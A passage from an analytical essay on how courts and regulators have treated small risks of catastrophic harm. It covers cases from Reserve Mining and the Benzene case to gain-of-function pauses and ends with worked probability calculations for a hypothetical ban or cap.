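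The experts disagreed widely about how much asbestos people were swallowing. One of the plaintiffs' witnesses calculated that people drinking Duluth's water for 18 years swallowed about two-thirds as many fibers as an asbestos worker does in four years. He assumed 25 million fibers per liter, twice the average that the trial court found. The company's witness thought people would have to drink water with several hundred million fibers per liter for 60 years to match a worker's exposure. Studies of Duluth found no extra cancers that the waste could explain, though cancers from asbestos take years to appear. Dr. Brown, a medical expert, testified that as a scientist he could not draw a conclusion either way, but that as a doctor he thought the fibers should not be in anyone's drinking water.

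In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the plant's discharges had to end, but overturned his order to close it immediately. The court accepted that harm was not "more likely than not", but federal water law allowed action against pollution "endangering" health, and the court read that word to include potential harm. It then weighed the danger against the plant's 3,000 jobs and the company's offer to spend $243 million on cleaning up. The court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land, or a year to shut down if Minnesota made a final decision to refuse it an acceptable site. The company had to act sooner on the dust in the air, because the evidence that inhaling asbestos causes disease was stronger.

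The judges thus took a precautionary approach to whether to restrict the company and something like a cost-benefit approach to how fast. This is close to Steel's idea of matching the remedy to the threat. But their weighing was flawed because they compared "unpredictable health effects" with the "clearly predictable" costs of closing the plant. A known cost will nearly always seem greater than an unknown danger in such a comparison, however large the danger might be.

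### Lead in gasoline

A year later, judges in Washington came closer to a formula. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate any fuel additive that "will endanger" public health. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from, so the agency could not isolate the harm done by cars.

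In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Five of the nine D.C. Circuit judges disagreed. They held that danger combines probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of a smaller one. The probability needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided", so if the possible harm is ten times as large, a tenth of the probability is enough.

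The break-even probability also falls as the harm grows. However, the judges' rule leaves out the activity's benefit, so it is only part of a cost-benefit test. It shows how the required probability should change as the harm grows, but not how high it should be for a given harm.

The judges also let the agency add lead from cars to lead from every other source, the kind of running total that Stefánsson's regulator needed for her farm chemicals. They contrasted "will endanger" with another part of the same Act, which required the agency to find an actual "adverse effect" before listing a pollutant for national air standards. Listing set off a long and costly series of duties for the states, so it made sense for Congress to demand stronger evidence first. Randall's formula likewise requires more evidence for a more potent remedy.

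Congress endorsed the precautionary reading in 1977, when it changed the test to whether an emission "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The judges who adopted that reading had also given great deference to the agency's interpretation of the statute, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

### Benzene and the significant risk

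The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) went further than the EPA. It assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone demonstrates a safe level, and it set limits as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, a common industrial chemical, and cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

Good evidence linked benzene to leukemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence of a link at 10 parts per million. One study had found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, when 1.4 would have been expected. The researchers first reported that exposures had generally been below 15 parts per million. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that they had relied on an old report that described the air in one of the two plants as "safe", at a time when "safe" meant up to 100 parts per million. Measurements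 at the other plant had reached 1,000 parts per million.

The new limit would have cost about $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million in the first year, to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. The cost came to $82,000 per worker for 300 workers in one part of the refining industry.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted against a stricter federal limit on workers' exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit, and that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might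 well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling gasoline vapor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

This is the evidence-threshold view, with the burden of proof on the agency. But Stevens's two figures are a million times apart, and he left the agency to decide how to treat risks in between. His one in a billion is also the risk from a single drink, while his one in a thousand is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who took five such drinks a day for 70 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 8,000, which is much nearer to the risk he thought might justify action.

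*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a comment on the Benzene case, called the decision a major setback for the agency. But in 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk, and it came to treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of death over a 45-year working life as a benchmark for significance. The Benzene case also left open whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question a year after the Benzene decision and upheld a limit on cotton dust that OSHA had set without weighing them. An American employer may therefore have to pay for a precaution whose costs exceed its benefits, provided that the risk is significant and the industry can afford it.

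### Injunctions before anyone is hurt

In these three cases, a statute had already lowered the standard of proof. Without such a statute, people who fear a disaster usually have to rely on ordinary law to seek an injunction, a court order to stop or limit an activity. One basis is nuisance law, which prohibits activities that unreasonably interfere with neighbors or the public. The Eighth Circuit noted that judges in most nuisance cases about health had required present harm or at least an immediate threat of it.

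*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) shows how strong the evidence of harm may have to be. A company with permits from the state's environmental agency was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in an Illinois village. Residents feared that the ground would sink and release the chemicals, or that the chemicals would react and explode. The company's experts thought the site was safe, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close it and remove the waste because the judges found it "highly probable" that the site would cause substantial injury.

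Under that test, the injury must be substantial, but its severity doesn't otherwise matter. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that a court should accept a lower probability for more severe harm. His version would let a court consider tail risks, while a court that required high probability could never stop the activity in the invented case.

In federal court, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) creates a similar obstacle. The Navy was training with sonar off southern California, and environmental groups feared that the noise would injure whales and other marine mammals. The Navy replied that nobody had documented such an injury there in 40 years of training. Lower courts had restricted the exercises, partly on the theory that a "possibility" of irreparable injury was enough for plaintiffs with a strong legal case. The Supreme Court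 rejected this and lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case, plaintiffs must show that:

- they are likely to win
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favors them
- the order would be in the public interest.

The majority also thought that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible injury to the animals. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, defended the older sliding scale, under which judges sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of the case was strong. The Supreme Court applied the majority's four requirements again in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024).

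Requiring likely harm makes sense because judges decide on preliminary injunctions before they have heard all the evidence. If possible harm were enough, almost anyone could halt almost any activity for months. But the threshold is the same for every harm, even one that would kill everyone. The experts put the chance of the hypothetical disaster at 0.1% a year at most, which is not likely in any ordinary sense.

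Plaintiffs could try to avoid the problem by claiming that their injury is the exposure to risk, which is certain, rather than the disaster. They would need a judge to accept that imposing a risk is itself a harm, which philosophers who hold the rights view still dispute. *Winter* also binds only federal courts, so it does not bind the California court hearing the 2026 suit against AI developers.

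### Residual and hypothetical risks

In 1978, Germany's Constitutional Court considered a small risk of serious harm from nuclear power. The government had licensed a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A lower court asked whether the law on nuclear licenses was compatible with the constitution, which protects life and health. The Constitutional Court upheld the law, reasoning that if the legislature had to rule out every possible danger to those rights, the state could hardly license any technology.

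The judges held that the state could license a reactor only if, according to the latest science and technology, a damaging accident was practically impossible. Any uncertainty beyond what they called the limits of practical reason was a "residual risk" that all citizens had to bear as part of living in society.

The court answered Nozick's question about how small a risk of violating someone's rights is permissible, but it did not give a number. The limit also becomes stricter over time, because operators have to keep up with scientific progress. But "practically impossible" covers anything experts consider negligible, so the protection depends on how well they can recognize a very small probability. Germany amended the underlying law in 2002 to end licenses for new nuclear power plants, and its last reactors closed in 2023.

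European Union judges drew the line between weak evidence and none in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban, but the Council, which represents the member governments, imposed one. Pfizer challenged the ban, and the court upheld it.

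The judges held that governments may not base a precaution on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. Governments may act before scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, as long as the data available at the time adequately support it. Politicians could also depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons backed by other scientific evidence. Since 2006 the EU has banned the use of any antibiotic to promote growth.

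The word "hypothetical" can mislead here. In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a German study of genetically modified crops that sorts risks into three categories. "Probabilistic" risks are supported by both theory and data. "Hypothetical" risks fit accepted theory, but nobody has the data to put a probability on them. "Speculative" risks lack both kinds of support. The study's example of a hypothetical risk is that resistance genes from crops might pass to bacteria in the human gut, much like the fear about virginiamycin. In these terms, the judges allowed governments to act on hypothetical risks but not on speculative ones. That is the precautionary view with something like Resnik's plausibility requirement, and it shows that a court can exclude bare possibilities without requiring a probability.

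### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared that it might create a black hole or a strangelet that would destroy the Earth, which physicists considered extremely unlikely. They argued mainly that the American government had helped pay for the collider without first studying its environmental effects, as the law requires for major federal projects.

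The judge dismissed the suit that September for lack of jurisdiction. She found that the collider was not a major federal project, because the United States had contributed less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the machine. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It held that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of injury, and that even if the European collider destroyed the Earth, the lack of an American study would not be the cause.

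Opponents of CERN's experiments also failed in European courts. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German woman who wanted her government to use its CERN membership to stop the experiments. The judges found that she had not coherently explained how the experiments could cause the disaster she feared, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. They added that she had to show some conceivable link between the experiments and the harm, even if the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth.

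The German answer is a sensible reply to Pascal's mugger, since it stops people from winning a case just by describing a worse catastrophe. Beyleveld and Brownsword defend a contrasting principle for "extreme uncertainty", when regulators can say only that a probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. They hold that a regulator may then rationally prevent the harm if it would be worse than losing the activity's benefits. If bare possibilities count, that comparison makes the size of the harm decisive.

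The American rulings are a much poorer guide, because the judges decided who could sue whom without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The plaintiffs would have lost on the same grounds even if the collider had been dangerous.

### Limits stated as numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has published numerical limits on risk, which most judges avoid doing. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a job as unacceptably dangerous, except in unusual circumstances, if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed in a year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE considers the risk "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask for more precautions. For a single accident that could kill 50 people or more, the limit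 is a 1 in 5,000 chance of it happening in a year.

An employer who is within the limits still has to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The idea comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Parliament put the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the main safety statute in 1974. In 2007 the European Court of Justice rejected a complaint that this qualification made British law too lenient.

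The duty resembles the cost-benefit test but favors safety. In the earlier notation, an employer has to take a precaution unless

C > d × r × p × L

where d, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1. Suppose new equipment would halve the yearly risk of death for 100 workers from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. It would prevent one death every 40 years on average, which is worth $125,000 a year at $5 million a life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the equipment if it cost more than that. With a factor of 3, the employer would have to pay up to $375,000. HSE has not fixed a general value for d, so employers and inspectors can still disagree about borderline cases.

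The table compares HSE's limits with figures that regulators use for airliners and nuclear power. The American nuclear figures are goals and guidelines, not legal limits.

| Harm | Where it applies | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | British workplaces | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public | British workplaces | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Accident that kills 50 or more | British industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year |
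| Accident that kills 100 or more | British nuclear sites | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Severe damage to a reactor's core | American nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor |
| Early death of a neighbor from a reactor accident | American nuclear plants | about 1 in 2 million a year |
| Catastrophe from any one type of system failure | Airliners in the US and Europe | about 1 in a billion per flight hour |

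The aviation figure looks by far the strictest, in large part because it covers a single type of failure during a single hour of flight. Regulators chose it by assuming that an airliner has about a hundred possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, with a combined probability of 1 in 10 million per hour. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would therefore have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of such a catastrophe each year, which is slightly above HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. The Federal Aviation Administration revised its rule on these failures in 2024 but still requires catastrophic ones to be "extremely improbable".

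HSE's system combines several of the four views. The upper limits protect each person regardless of the benefit to others, as the rights view requires, and they are stricter for the public than for workers, who are paid and have some choice about the risk. Between these limits and the "broadly acceptable" level, employers compare costs and benefits. The "broadly acceptable" level works like a de minimis threshold, though the legal duty to take reasonable precautions still applies below it.

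The system was not designed for catastrophes as large as the one in the invented case. For accidents that kill 50 people, its limit allows an average of one death per century at a site. The *Ethyl* judges' rule implies that the permitted probability should fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident that killed a million people would then need a probability below 1 in 100 million a year. The experts' median estimate in the invented case is a thousand times higher than that.

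Nobody can confirm such a small probability by waiting for accidents. At the aviation limit, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years, on average, to have one failure. In many dangerous industries, operators instead have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The paper stresses that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made to reduce danger throughout its development, not just because it survives its test flights. It also warns of "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the operator already wanted to do.

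## What followed when activities were restricted, or left alone, on uncertain evidence

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to restrict harmless activities. Its defenders point to asbestos, where governments acted decades too late. Finding out which mistake is more common would require taking a fair sample of past decisions and checking which of the feared risks were real. One attempt started with the critics' examples rather than a fair sample.

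### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They defined high confidence as 67% or more. To judge the evidence, they consulted reviews by international scientific bodies first, then national ones, then the journals. Their list breaks down as follows:

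| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics considered only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

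Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced is too strong, because some of the 32 undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms. The true count could be anywhere from 4 to 36. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that an earlier version of the review called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values.

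The definition also leaves out the common complaint that a regulation costs too much for the risk it removes. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some high-altitude forests, but that doesn't show whether any particular limit on power stations was worth the cost. The review can't show which error is more common either. It compares its four false alarms with the agency's collection of cases where governments ignored early warnings, but the agency chose those cases to illustrate that mistake.

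Only two of the four false alarms led to restrictions. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that scientists now think is irrelevant to humans. They also withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve other irradiated foods. In a third case, the US Department of Agriculture instead had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.

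The fourth was a vaccination campaign. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before the government suspended the program over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. By then officials knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

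This was a false alarm, but the decision may not have been a bad one. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million made sense at any probability of a pandemic above about 2%, and several theories at the time suggested a much higher probability. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists then knew, but they criticize the way it was made. Officials barely discussed one adviser's suggestion to stockpile the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

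### What a mistaken restriction costs

Hansen and Tickner think the costs of false alarms are mostly financial and short-lived, but that depends on whether people have a substitute. Food companies could replace saccharin with other sweeteners, and cleaner processing plants could partly replace irradiation.

The loss may be much greater when a restriction keeps people from ever having a technology. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, note that this loss is hard to assess because people hardly miss what they never had. Nuclear power is the usual example. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites a count of 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and 194 in the three decades after it. If power companies burned coal instead of building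 more reactors, the added air pollution could have killed many people.

But it is hard to tell how much of the decline resulted from precaution. As Hansen and Tickner point out, American utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Within another fourteen months they had delayed 122, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

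Japan provides better evidence, because its reactors stopped for a known reason. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, the reactors shut down one after another and mostly stayed shut while the government rewrote its safety rules. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate the effects of the higher prices. They found that people used less electricity and that more people died in very cold weather.

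The researchers estimated that the shutdown caused about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They suggested that it had killed more people than the accident, which caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, most of them from the evacuation rather than radiation. They later published the study under a more neutral title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

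A government needs a different comparison from theirs, because closing the reactors could only prevent a future accident. The estimate works out at about 320 deaths a year from the shutdown. If the next accident would also kill 1,232 people, the shutdown had to prevent one roughly every four years to save as many people as it killed. Japan had run commercial reactors for about 45 years and had one accident on that scale. On deaths alone, the shutdown seems to have done more harm than good unless the next accident was likely to be far worse. A full comparison would also include the homes and farmland that an accident makes unusable, and the air pollution from the fossil fuel burned in place of nuclear power.

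Some of the harm also came from how the government dealt with the shortage. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that official campaigns to save electricity increased deaths on extremely hot days, mainly because people followed the advice to use less air conditioning. A government that closes power stations could make the restriction less deadly by exempting old and sick people from such advice and helping them with their bills.

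### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried most about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread, but nobody could estimate the probability.

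The moratorium was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the suspected danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these ideas into conditions for its grants in 1976 and began to relax them within three years.

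Restrictions on recombinant DNA research delayed most researchers by a few months, and some who studied tumor viruses by several years. In return, they gained some evidence about the danger. In one test, scientists gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, which is now used to make most of the world's insulin.

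Scientists have repeated these experiments so often that the safety record is stronger evidence than a few years without a disaster would be. If each experiment had about a 3 in a million chance of causing a disaster, there would be only a 5% chance of completing a million of them safely. A million experiments without a disaster would therefore be good evidence that the average risk is lower than that, as long as somebody would have noticed a disaster. It would not show that the first precautions were unnecessary, because nobody had that record in 1974.

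### Beef on the bone

British ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe, despite an epidemic of mad cow disease. In 1996 scientists linked the cattle disease to a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the human brain and is always fatal. So when experiments in 1997 suggested that nerve tissue close to the bone could be infectious, the government acted at once. That December it banned the sale of beef on the bone, including ribs, T-bone steaks and oxtail.

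The government's scientific advisers had estimated about a 5% chance of a single human case in the coming year. That is an expected loss of 0.05 lives, or $250,000 at $5 million a life. Britain had about 58 million people, so the ban would pass the cost-benefit test only if it cost less than half a cent per person. It almost certainly cost butchers, farmers and people who liked ribs of beef more than that.

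The rights view doesn't support the ban either, because diners could have read a warning and decided for themselves. The best argument for it was that the advisers might be badly wrong, as officials had been before 1996. The government lifted the ban in December 1999. About 178 people in Britain have died of the disease, but we can't judge from their deaths whether the ban worked, because most of them were probably infected years before it and, on the advisers' figures, two years of the ban would have prevented a tenth of a case on average.

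### The volcanic ash closure

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash across Europe in April 2010. Two Boeing 747s had lost power in all four engines after flying through volcanic ash, one in 1982 and the other in 1989, although both crews restarted the engines and landed. International guidance therefore told pilots to avoid ash, and regulators and engine makers had never agreed on a safe concentration. When forecasters predicted ash over most of northern Europe, the authorities closed the airspace, for six days in many places.

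Airlines canceled about 100,000 flights. Oxford Economics, in a report for the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated that the disruption cost the world economy $4.7 billion, or about $47,000 per canceled flight. If a crash costs roughly $1 billion in lives and property, the closure was worthwhile only if each flight would have had more than about a 1 in 21,000 chance of crashing, which amounts to almost five crashes in six days.

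Nobody had shown whether the risk was anywhere near that high. Several airlines flew test flights during the closure and found no damage. On 20 April, British regulators and the manufacturers agreed to allow flights through ash of up to 2 milligrams per cubic meter, which let most flights resume while keeping aircraft out of the densest ash. Sigurdur Gislason and colleagues later examined the particles, found them unusually sharp and abrasive, and concluded that the concern had been justified.

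Both judgments can be right. The authorities had good reason to fear the ash, but they needed an expensive blanket closure because nobody had settled on an ash limit in the two decades since the second engine failure, though they then set one in less than a week.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the leaders of the two studies and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause such work on H5N1 for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

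In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government imposed a pause on new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk that year. They used records from secure American laboratories to estimate that there were about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratories each year. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%, which gives a yearly risk of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory. They thought such a pandemic could kill from 2 million to 1.4 billion people. At the top of both ranges, the expected loss was over a million deaths per laboratory per year.

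Fouchier replied that these records had little bearing on his own laboratory, which had much stronger protections, vaccinated its staff and used a virus that antiviral drugs could treat. Allowing for these differences, he calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. They answered that he had greatly overestimated how much his precautions reduced the risk. Neither side had observed a pandemic starting in this way, so most of the difference between the estimates came from assumptions about how well safeguards work and how far an infection would spread.

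The critics also made an ethical argument. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that scientists should not run experiments that endanger life if they can get the same benefits by safer means. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, explains that weighing risks against benefits therefore means counting only the benefits a dangerous experiment adds to those of safer alternatives, which may be far less than everything scientists learn from it. A legislator who accepts this can justify a restriction at a much lower probability of disaster.

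The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. In 2016 *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned that the longer the moratorium lasted, the more likely important work was to go undone or move elsewhere. There was reason to expect a long wait, since an earlier proposal for overseeing risky biology had produced no policy for almost five years. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes, replaced it with a review of funding for experiments that might enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, wanted the government to publish these reviews before the experiments began.

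Policy has since become stricter. In May 2025, the day before a broader set of rules was due to take effect, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended federally funded research of this kind elsewhere until his science office wrote a replacement policy, but the office missed its 120-day deadline. COVID-19 has shown how much harm a pandemic can do, but it hasn't settled who was right about the laboratories, because investigators still disagree about whether the virus escaped from one.

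### Why a quiet outcome proves so little

No catastrophe followed any of these four restrictions, but that does not show they were needless. If the true risk was 1 in 1,000, there would have been no catastrophe 999 times in 1,000 even without a restriction.

Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that an activity is harmless and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. She permits it, and a year passes quietly. Her probability that it is dangerous should fall from 50% to

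0.5 × 0.999 ÷ (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5) ≈ 49.97%

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that an activity is dangerous, meaning that it carries a very small risk of disaster each year. If she allows it and fifty years pass without a disaster, her estimate should still be about 49%. If she had banned it, her estimate would still be exactly 50%, because no disaster could have happened under the ban whether or not the activity was dangerous. A single disaster would raise it to 100%. People who judge by results will therefore believe that precautions were wasted until a disaster happens, and then believe that there were far too few.

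The same reasoning applies to activities that governments left alone. Judges refused to stop the Large Hadron Collider, and no strangelet from it has harmed anyone, but the result would almost certainly have been the same if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

The absence of harm is more informative when the prediction has a date or the danger has many chances to appear. The swine flu forecast was for the next winter, so its failure was clear by spring. If each of the 100,000 canceled flights had carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of crashing, flying them all would have led to about ten crashes on average. If they had all landed safely, that would have been strong evidence that the risk was lower. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, there would still have been a 37% chance of no crashes.

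For rarer disasters, studying the mechanism directly is usually more useful than waiting. Scientists cleared saccharin by finding out how it caused tumors in rats. Fears about recombinant DNA faded partly because researchers tested whether altered bacteria could infect mice. A laboratory can also count its spills and infections, which are far more common than pandemics. But careful people can start from such a record and reach estimates of pandemic risk that differ by a factor of millions, as Fouchier and his critics did.

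## How a wide range of probabilities should enter the decision

In the invented case, the experts' median estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, and at that figure neither the ban nor the cap is worth its cost. But the true probability could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower. A legislator who follows the cost-benefit view should base her decision on the mean of the possible probabilities, not the median. With a range this wide, the mean can be many times larger than the median.

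### Why the mean matters

Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 90% chance that an activity is harmless and a 10% chance that it has a 1 in 1,000 probability of causing a disaster this year. Her median estimate of the probability is zero, but the overall probability is a tenth of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Her expected loss is the same as if she knew the probability was 1 in 10,000. The spread of possible probabilities affects the expected loss only through their average, weighted by how likely each is to be the true one.

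To find the mean in the invented case, she has to assume a shape for the experts' uncertainty. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The true probability is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. These two possibilities don't cancel out in the mean, because multiplying the median by ten adds 9 in 100,000, while dividing it by ten subtracts only 0.9 in 100,000.

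If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

In a bell curve, 95% of the values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The ends of the experts' range are 100 times above and below the median, so

1.96 × s = ln 100 ≈ 4.61, which gives s ≈ 2.35 and e^(s²/2) ≈ 16

The mean is therefore about 1.6 in 10,000, sixteen times the median. The expected loss rises from $100 million a year to about $1.6 billion, which exceeds the activity's $1 billion benefit, so the ban now passes the cost-benefit test. The cap prevents about $1.3 billion of expected losses at a cost of $300 million, for a net gain of about $960 million a year over no restriction, compared with $580 million for the ban.

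On these assumptions, there is about a 16% chance that the true probability is above the break-even point. The legislator would therefore probably be restricting an activity that was worth its risk. She could still be right to do so, just as people are right to buy fire insurance they will probably never use.

### When the tail is an artefact

If the median stays the same, a wider range of probabilities raises the mean and so strengthens the case for restriction. If the range extended only a factor of 10 either side of the median, the mean would be twice the median and both restrictions would fail the test. The cap would pass at a factor of about 24, and the ban at about 67. At a factor of 1,000, the mean would be 1 in 200 a year. It would be strange if campaigners could get an activity banned just by showing that nobody knows much about it.

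Part of the problem is the assumed lognormal curve, which allows impossible probabilities greater than 1. At a factor of 1,000, these contribute about 60% of the mean. In the original case they contribute less than 1%, but about 65% of the mean comes from probabilities above 1 in 1,000, the top of the experts' range. The likelihoods of those values came from the analyst's choice of curve, not from any expert's estimate.

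The table shows how other assumptions change the result. The last two columns compare each restriction with leaving the activity alone.

| Assumed spread of probabilities | Expected loss a year | Net gain from ban | Net gain from cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the median is exactly right | $100 million | −$900 million | −$220 million |
| Lognormal, cut off at 1 in 1,000 | $565 million | −$435 million | +$150 million |
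| Even on a logarithmic scale across the experts' range | $1.09 billion | +$90 million | +$570 million |
| Lognormal, cut off at 1 in 100 | $1.14 billion | +$140 million | +$610 million |
| Full lognormal | $1.58 billion | +$580 million | +$960 million |

The case for the ban depends heavily on the shape of the curve, but the cap is worthwhile under every assumption except the one that leaves out the uncertainty. A legislator can therefore support the cap without deciding which curve is right.

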